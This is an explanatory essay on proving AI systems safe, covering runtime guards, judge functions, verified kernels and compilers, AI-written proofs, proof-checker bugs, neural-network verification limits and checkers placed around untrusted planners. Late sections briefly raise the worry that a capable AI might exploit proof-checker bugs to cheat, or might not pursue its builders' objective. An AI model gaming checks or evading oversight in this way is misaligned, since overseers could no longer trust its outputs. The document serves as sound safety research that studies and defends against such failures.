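1. A system satisfies the requirement if and only if p(σ) is true for every run σ of the system. The guard can therefore judge each run separately.
2. If a finite run τ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of τ. The program might end at τ, so the guard can't let τ happen in the hope that later steps will put things right.
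3. If σ is unacceptable, then some finite beginning of σ is already unacceptable. Otherwise the guard would never have a moment at which to act.

Requirements that meet these conditions are safety properties, whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Hamlen and colleagues report that Viswanathan added a fourth condition, that an algorithm can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. This excludes a judge that would have to solve the halting problem before letting a message through.

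Most of Schneider's examples are from computer security:

| Requirement | Can a guard enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program never opens a file without permission | Yes | The guard can block the attempt |
| A program sends nothing after it has read a file | Yes | The guard only has to remember whether the program has read one |
| A customer who has paid eventually gets the service | No | The service could always come later |
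| Nobody waits more than a minute for a resource | No | The guard can't stop the clock |
| Nobody waits more than a thousand program steps | Yes | The guard can stop the program first |
| Nobody can work out a secret from the program's output | No | It depends on what the output would have been with a different secret |

The one-minute limit is a safety property, and a builder may be able to prove that a particular design always meets it. But a guard attached to an arbitrary program can't enforce it, because time passes even if the guard stops the program. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a guard can block from those it can only observe. A guard can observe but not block much of what happens after an AI's message reaches people.

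A builder can sometimes satisfy a requirement that no guard can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence untrusted programs must not discover. A program satisfies this requirement if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. A guard can't enforce this, because it would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. But a builder can easily rewrite every program so that its directory listings leave the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. Removing an ability can be much easier than detecting its misuse, because the builder doesn't have to work out which programs would misuse it.

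Hamlen and colleagues also found that some requirements meet Schneider's conditions even though no guard can enforce them. To enforce a requirement, a guard must be able to intervene in a way that the requirement permits. A guard that can only stop the program can't enforce a rule that the program must never stop. Stopping is usually safe for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight.

A guard also has to act in time. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. To verify that signal, the guard would have to determine whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can do for every program. If the guard waits until the first program does use it again, two programs may already be using the resource. Similarly, blocking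 an AI's next message does nothing about a dangerous one that people have already read.

Guards can make a system much less useful. Schneider notes that a guard that enforces a strict requirement also enforces every weaker one that follows from it. A builder can therefore replace a requirement that is hard to check with a stricter one that is easy to check. The rule against sending anything after reading a file is a simple way to keep the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks every innocent email the program would have sent afterwards.

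A guard also can't make a system useful. "The system eventually finds a cure" is a liveness property, and an interpreter meets its specification even if the program it runs never sends anything. Any useful ideas have to come from the guarded system, because the guard can only decide which outputs to let through.

### Building safe systems from safe parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed combining a guard of this kind with their method for building AI systems. The method uses only parts that provably have a desired property and operations that provably preserve it, so every system built this way has the property. The proof is by induction, as for the lift controller, but each step is now a step in building the system. A longer version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

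Suppose the property is "every output is between 0 and 1". Averaging the outputs of two models with this property preserves it, but adding them may not, since 0.7 + 0.6 is 1.3. If averaging is the only permitted operation, a builder can combine any number of these models without checking the result. The method requires a list of operations that preserve the desired property, and nobody has such a list for harmlessness.

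To enforce a property that the parts don't guarantee, Melo and colleagues use a judge function. Let M be any model that always finishes, and let J(i, o) be true if output o is acceptable for input i. They assume that J is computable and that every input has at least one acceptable output. The builder prepares one of these, o⁺(i), as a substitute. The guarded model M′ works as follows:

- If J(i, M(i)) is true, M′(i) = M(i).
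- If J(i, M(i)) is false, M′(i) = o⁺(i).

J(i, M′(i)) is then true for every input, however badly M behaves. This works like the interpreter's gate, except that it replaces a rejected output instead of withholding it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that running J takes extra time and that the substitute may be a worse answer than the original. They consider defining J the main practical difficulty. They also note that the same construction can make a model provably misaligned, so the proof is only as good as the judge J.

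Melo and colleagues require the model to halt because the judge examines its final output. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop by calling the model repeatedly, and this loop may have no limit. Melo and colleagues observe that some methods for improving a model's reasoning deliberately prolong it by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish.

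Their simplest remedy is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a machine with one megabit of memory. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take two weeks to reach 2⁸⁰. They would also limit the number of final states to about 32 so that specialists could examine each one.

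Another suggestion, which the 2025 version develops further, is to give the system an objective that penalizes running for too long. The utility of reaching state s at time t is U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward and C is a penalty that keeps growing and eventually exceeds any possible reward. Melo and colleagues write that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system really maximizes U. Their architecture was meant to solve the problem that a trained system may not pursue the objective its builders gave it. A counter is better because it stops the system whatever its objective.

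They also overstate what halting achieves when they write that it makes a system's other properties decidable. For any program T, we can write a program W that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs "bad" if T has stopped and "good" if it hasn't. W halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" for some n if and only if T eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given always-halting program ever outputs "bad" would therefore solve the halting problem.

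The claim is correct if the input also has a fixed size, as it does for an ordinary feed-forward network. Melo and colleagues add that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

Halting isn't necessary for safety either, provided that no output leaves the system until the judge has approved it. The guest program in the interpreter can run forever without sending a forbidden message. A halting guarantee ensures that an answer will arrive, which matters a great deal to users, and also to safety when a missing answer is dangerous. If an agent acts on every pass through its loop, the judge needs to check each action in light of the earlier ones, because the agent may cause harm before it produces its final output.

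### The objection from finite machines

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita objected to the proposal in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt doesn't remove the undecidability, and relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the relation "is connected to". A first-order sentence describes such a structure using its relations, words like "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". The theorem is that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, even if it runs forever.

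The proof turns halting into a question about finite structures. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M: the objects form a grid of times and tape positions, the first row is M's starting configuration, each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and M stops in some row. If M stops, the record of its run is a finite structure in which φ is true. If M never stops, φ is false in every finite structure, so "not φ" is true in all of them.

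Suppose an algorithm could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures. To find out whether M stops, we would run M and the listing algorithm side by side. Either M would stop or "not φ" would appear on the list, and we would have solved the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes in his Corollary 2 that certifying safety across all finite hardware configurations is undecidable, but that certifying it for any fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search. The second result is what Melo and colleagues need for a single network with inputs of a fixed size. The theorem rules out another universal verifier, one that determines whether any given first-order sentence holds in every finite structure, but a builder has only one system and one specification to verify.

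Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't prevent a single proof from covering machines of every size. The three checks for the interpreter don't depend on how much memory the guest has, so they apply to any amount. Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee for all configurations because an AI that modifies itself might turn into any of them. Self-modification raises problems of its own, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a guarantee for a particular design.

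The second, more practical part of his objection is that even for a fixed finite structure, deciding whether a specification holds is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, although nobody has proved it. A specification that is "decidable by exhaustive search" could therefore require a search that no computer will ever finish.

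This is a good argument against relying on exhaustive search but a much weaker one against proofs, because hardness describes how the work grows over an infinite family of questions, including the worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the result doesn't make every specification intractable. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to search for perfect play. But a proof that a chess program makes only legal moves doesn't need that search, because it follows the structure of the code. The worst case is more worrying for a trained neural network, whose structure may offer no such shortcut.

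He derives a trilemma from the two results: no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. A verifier can still be sound and fast if it gives up completeness. The checker for the interpreter's three steps is both, even though the interpreter can run any program a computer can. Universality alone therefore can't support his broader conclusion that a system expressive enough to be an AGI can't be certified. That conclusion has to rest on open-ended self-modification, which his definition of an AGI also includes.

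Gumbau Mezquita describes the remaining option in discussing how to contain an AI. If the AI has to supply a proof before each action, he writes, the verifier can remain fast, but the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. If a guard uses a restricted language, the AI can't make any decision that the language can't express. He considers these losses permanent, and he is right that better engineering will never remove them completely. But none of his theorems establishes how large the losses are. That depends on how many of the actions people want from an AI have proofs that someone can find and a machine can check in time.

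## What has been proved about real software and real neural networks?

Whether useful programs have proofs that someone can find is partly an empirical question. For ordinary software, there is good evidence that they do, and AI made that evidence much stronger in 2026. For neural networks, verifiers can prove narrow properties, but nobody has proved anything like general safety for a large language model.

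### An operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. seL4 is a small kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA. Its developers' paper, *seL4* (2010), describes how they proved that the kernel's C code always follows an exact specification. Yampolskiy quotes one of the developers, Gerwin Klein, on unexpected behavior.

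The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract describes what each operation does but not how. For example, it allows the kernel to choose any ready program to run next. The second specifies the method, in which the programs with the highest priority take turns. The third is the C code, which implements that method with linked lists and pointers. The team proved that the second description refines the first and the C code refines the second, meaning that each allows only behavior that the more abstract one allows.

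This extends the method of invariants from one machine to two. Let R(s, σ) mean that state s of the detailed machine corresponds to state σ of the abstract one. The condition to prove is

∀s ∀s′ ∀σ [ if R(s, σ) and a step leads from s to s′, then some abstract step leads from σ to a state σ′ with R(s′, σ′) ]

If the starting states correspond, every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows. The team could therefore prove many further properties about the specification, where the work is easier, and know that they hold for the code. The kernel never crashes, never reads or writes beyond the end of an array, and always returns from a call. The model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access, so these guarantees hold whatever those programs do. The interpreter's gate worked in the same way for every guest, but seL4 is a kernel that people can use.

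seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500, and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has 200,000 lines in a language called Isabelle/HOL, or about 27 for each line of C it covers. Designing and writing the kernel took two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team expected that a second kernel of this kind would cost about eight person-years in total, twice the estimate for one built without any proof.

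Some of that money went toward better code. Proving that the C code matched the detailed description exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. Many of the others could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The developers wrote seL4 so that they could prove it correct. They started with a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes a function's side effects explicit, then translated it into C by hand. The kernel runs with interrupts off except at a few chosen points, so the team never had to consider two parts of it running at once. The programmers gave up some ordinary features of C, including "goto". They moved device drivers and decisions about sharing memory out of the kernel, and limited the proof to computers with one processor. Even so, seL4 was about as fast as similar kernels. Yudkowsky attributed the same approach to bridge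 engineers, who pick a design they can analyze.

The design also determined how much work later changes took. One new operation took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke important invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

In 2010 the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C, which removed the need to trust the compiler. It also reports proofs that seL4 enforces its access rules and can be set up to stop programs from passing information to each other. By then the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof and no violations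 of a verified property since 2009. That record comes from the project itself and covers only properties the team has proved, which still depend on the hardware behaving as modelled.

### A compiler that survived a bug hunt

Another program, the CompCert compiler, has better independent evidence. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a bug in it can make a correct program do the wrong thing. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy built CompCert with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behavior.

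*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports tests of CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and looks for compilers that translate them wrongly. seL4's page on its proofs quotes the result. Csmith found errors in every other tested compiler's middle end, the stage that optimizes the program, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, despite about six years of processor time spent on CompCert. The few that Csmith had found in earlier versions were outside what Leroy had proved.

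This is strong evidence that proofs prevent real bugs, because the testers tried hard to find some and had found them everywhere else. It also shows why it is important to check what a proof covers.

### How AI has changed the cost

Formal verification remained rare because few projects could commit 20 person-years of expert work to it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that work language models could take over. In the test, a model receives a specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires every digit of the result to be 0 or 1, and the result's value to equal the sum of the inputs.

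The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and Lean, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Dafny and Verus leave many of the small proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to direct the proof itself. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
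|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the results don't show that the models could have written seL4. Some of the accepted proofs were also valid but didn't prove what people had intended. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the accepted solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language.

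In an older set of Dafny tasks, the program already exists and only the proof is missing. The best result on these tasks was 68% in June 2024. About a year later, the best single model reached 89%, and all the models together reached 96%.

By October 2026 this work had moved from exercises to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to try to crash it. Claude turned each test into a specification and proved that no input could cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 places where data enters these libraries,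 for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. Those limits still allow more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, so testing could not have provided the same guarantees.

According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for each compiled program of about 18,000 instructions. The total is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed.

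The developers of these libraries had not written them to be provable, so builders may have more freedom than the seL4 project suggests. But the property proved is much weaker, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the stronger kind of result for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard.

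### A proof that nobody had read

One worry about proofs of this size is that no person can read them. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. At 40 lines a page and a page a minute, reading it would take almost ten months without sleep.

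The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they had checked four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accept every step.

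People had to do only the first of these by reading. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and it is short. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number s:

∀s [ if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2 ]

Reading the formal statement matters because it can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. The four criteria come from the mathematics blog Xena, whose post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all the numbers be zero. The post also discusses 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI had published with Lean code a month earlier. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Some statements are also far longer than that of the Riemann hypothesis. To check the statement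 of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the complete proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. It was exported as a plain file so that it could not run malicious code. According to Sutherland, one checking program accepted it in less than 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, each on a large server.

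Understanding the proof took much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, was published two days after the announcement. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proved outright. For at least a few days, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true but could not follow why.

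Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The length of a machine-written proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem is or how much labor the machine saved. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof in 11 days, but a person might have needed far fewer lines.

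This helps a builder who will run only programs with accepted proofs, because even an untrusted AI could write the proofs.

### Who checks the checker?

All this depends on the proof checker being correct. In Lean, a small program called the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system) does the final check, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published the proof, which was produced with AI assistance and appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

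A separate checker called nanoda, written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted the false proof. Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, took this as evidence that second checkers are hardly worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He had a point about the historical record, but within days a cybersecurity AI found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, but they suggest that two checkers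 rarely fail in the same place, as does the Collatz proof, which needed two different bugs.

A better answer is to verify the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker proved never to accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof, closely supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, and the official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still cause a wrong answer, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to occur in the same form in two unrelated compilers.

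As Yampolskiy argued, something is always left to trust. The proof about con-leche assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any such proof has to assume something that Lean itself cannot prove, unless Lean is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory remains consistent when we add infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. Set theorists have studied such sets for a century without finding a contradiction. The risk that one exists is very small compared with the other ways an AI system might go wrong.

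Bugs in a proof checker are a bigger risk than flaws in its logic, especially if the proof comes from a capable AI that would benefit from cheating. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that some people worried that AI agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, so a checker that guards against an advanced AI has to withstand deliberate attack, which few earlier checkers had to do.

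### A network with two neurons

Neural networks are harder to verify than programs because nobody can explain what each of the millions or billions of numbers set by training is for. The programmers who wrote the seL4 kernel could explain why each line was there, whereas someone verifying a neural network usually has to work from the arithmetic alone.

A tiny example shows how. In many networks, each neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by some number, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called ReLU: ReLU(z) is z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons:

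- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The proof method that needs the least computation is to work out a range for each neuron and combine the ranges. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows for both neurons to be at 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

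We can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The specification therefore holds. But every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give 2³⁰⁰ cases.

A third method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x without splitting. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. This gives

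h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add these, x cancels out and y ≤ 1, so here the lines happen to give the exact answer. In larger networks they usually lose precision at each layer, so modern verifiers use lines first and split only the neurons where that loss matters. A verifier that used only ranges or lines would be sound but not complete.

This approach has worked for small controllers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested a verifier called Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that the network advises a sharp right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They could write down this real safety requirement because the inputs have a clear physical meaning.

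Verifiers have since moved on to much larger networks. An annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared them since 2020, and its 2022 problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the properties for image classifiers are much narrower. The usual one is that the label stays the same for every picture x′ that differs only slightly from a given picture x:

∀x′ [ if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, then f(x′) = f(x) ]

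A proof of this covers infinitely many pictures, but all of them look almost identical to x. It also doesn't show that the label is correct. Nobody can state "the network recognizes every pedestrian" in this form, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. So for large networks, the lack of a specification is as much of an obstacle as the lack of a proof. Leading language models are also thousands of times larger than VGG-16.

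### What the hardness results show

Several theorems suggest that better verifiers won't remove the difficulty. The best known of these is Katz and colleagues' 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses these theorems to argue that nobody can generally guarantee that an AI system will behave as intended in open-ended conditions.

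The reason is that a network can imitate a logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1). With these two operations we can build a network that computes any formula F. The inputs could also be fractions, so for each input x we subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the output. This quantity is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between, so the output reaches 1 if and only if some choice of true and false makes F true. A fast verifier for the property "the output is always below 1" would therefore let us quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, including scheduling and circuit-design problems for which computer scientists have found no fast method in decades of trying.

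The 2026 result on transformers, the type of network behind language models, is worse. Großmann reports that Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with "unique hard attention". In these simplified transformers, each attention operation picks out one other position in the text, whereas in real ones it blends information from many. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems, whereas one for NP-complete problems is unlikely but still possible.

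*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI safety. According to Großmann's summary, it shows that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. It also shows that no finite number of observations can generally certify such a property if the possible inputs are unlimited.

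The undecidability result again rules out a universal verifier, this time for AI architectures. The result about observations is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't affect proofs like the one about the lift controller, which needed no observations.

NP-hardness needs a more careful answer, because it applies to ordinary networks of fixed size. Like the PSPACE-hardness in Gumbau Mezquita's objection, it concerns the worst cases, and the difficult networks may look like the logical puzzles above. A particular chosen network may still have a short proof, as the two-neuron network did. Großmann himself says these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

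But the theorems give no reason to expect that a particular trained network will be easy to verify, either. Verification of arbitrary programs is undecidable, which is worse than NP-hard, and the seL4 team succeeded because they chose a program that suited their methods. The equivalent for networks is to train them so that simple bounds stay tight. Researchers have done this for image classifiers, but it usually makes them somewhat less accurate. No one knows whether a very capable network could lose that accuracy and still be useful.

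### Proofs from understanding, and code in place of networks

A person who understands how a program works can usually find a much shorter proof about it than someone who has only its instructions. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this kind of understanding also shortens proofs about networks. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the answers were right.

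The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof can avoid checking every list by using the network's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and then copy it to the output. The proof only has to show that these two steps work well enough. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more accurate understanding gave better bounds on accuracy.

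They also found that small deviations are a serious obstacle, because a trained network never follows its mechanism exactly and the proof has to allow for every difference. If the deviations have no pattern that the proof can use, it must assume that they all have the worst possible effect at once, and these worst cases add up across the network. This happened even in a one-layer network doing a task that a child could do.

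An alternative is to replace the network with ordinary code. Training may have discovered a good method, which someone could extract, rewrite as code, and then prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this as one route to provably safe systems. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and used a program that tried to convert each network into a finite-state machine and then into Python. This worked for 32 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that extraction solved.

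Extracted code of this kind is short enough to verify, and AI has since become much better at writing the proofs. It is unclear whether the method works for anything more complicated. Binary addition has a compact algorithm that a network can learn, but much of what a language model has learned may have no compact form, and code that reproduced all of it could be as hard to understand as the network.

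In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, because this had proved difficult. The team now favors safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Translations that are usually right can help people notice problems, but a proof needs a description of the model whose errors have a known limit. Nobody has such a description for today's largest models, so many proposals verify what a model produces rather than the model itself.

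## How would a verified checker make an unverified AI model safe?

Nobody can prove much about a large neural network, but builders can prove properties of a larger system that contains one. In such a system, the AI model proposes actions and a much simpler checker determines which ones take effect. If the proof covers every proposal the model could make, it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model.

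The interpreter with a single output channel had this structure, but its gate only compared messages with a fixed list. To judge an action by its consequences, a checker also needs a description of the world the action affects.

### A tank with an opaque planner

Suppose a water tank must never hold more than 100 units. Between 0 and 8 units flow in during each step, and nobody can predict how much. A planner, which is a large neural network, chooses how much to let out, and nobody understands how it makes its choices. A fallback valve can drain 10 units per step.

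Let x be the level at the start of a step, d the inflow and u the outflow. The level at the end is

x′ = max(0, x + d − u), where 0 ≤ d ≤ 8

The checker has x and u but not d, so it has to allow for an inflow of 8. A proposal is certain to be safe if x + 8 − u ≤ 100. Rearranging this gives the acceptance rule:

accept u if and only if u ≥ x − 92

If the checker rejects a proposal, it shuts the planner's outlet for that step and opens the fallback valve, which drains 10 units, or the whole tank if it holds less than 10.

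At a level of 95, the rule requires an outflow of at least 3. If the planner proposes 5, the level can't end above 98, so the checker accepts the proposal. If the planner proposes 2, the level could reach 101, so the checker rejects it and the fallback valve brings the level to between 85 and 93. At 92 or below, the checker accepts every proposal, because even an outflow of 0 is safe.

To prove that the limit always holds, suppose that the level is at most 100 at the start of a step. There are two cases:

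- The checker accepts u. Then x + d − u ≤ x + 8 − u ≤ 100, so x′ ≤ 100.
- The checker rejects u. At most 8 units flow in and the valve drains 10, so x′ ≤ max(0, x − 2) ≤ 100.

"The level is at most 100" is therefore an invariant, provided that it is true at the start. The proof does not depend on how the planner chooses u, so it would also hold for a random number generator or for a planner that was trying to cause a flood. However, the checker sometimes rejects actions that would have been harmless, as the outflow of 2 would have been with an inflow of 7 or less.

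The fallback also has to work in time. Suppose the valve takes a full step to open, and nothing drains during that step. A rejection at 95 could then let the level reach 103. The checker must leave room for one more step of inflow, so it accepts u only if x + 8 − u ≤ 92, which means u ≥ x − 84. Once the valve opens, it stays open until the level is back to 92 or below.

As with the lift that used a flag, the proof now needs a stronger invariant than the original, namely "the level is at most 100, and at most 92 whenever the fallback valve is closed". An accepted proposal leaves the level at 92 or below. A rejected one leaves it at 100 or below with the valve open, and the level never rises while the valve is open. A delay of one step therefore leaves the planner eight fewer units of room.

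### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a general definition of systems like this one. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had each been working on some version of the idea. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

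- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, this is the equation for x′ with its range of inflows.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as "the level never exceeds 100".
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For the tank, this is the proof together with the checker's rule.

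The definition adds a condition on each component. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the range of possible effects. The tank's model does this by allowing the largest inflow at every step.

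The AI can be produced by any method and doesn't have to be interpretable. The world model also allows specifications about what happens in the world, whereas a verifier without one can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, a specification can be "the car never hits anyone", a condition on positions and speeds that doesn't need a formula for what pedestrians look like. The proof would still need some limit on how wrong the car's sensors can be.

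Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
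| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
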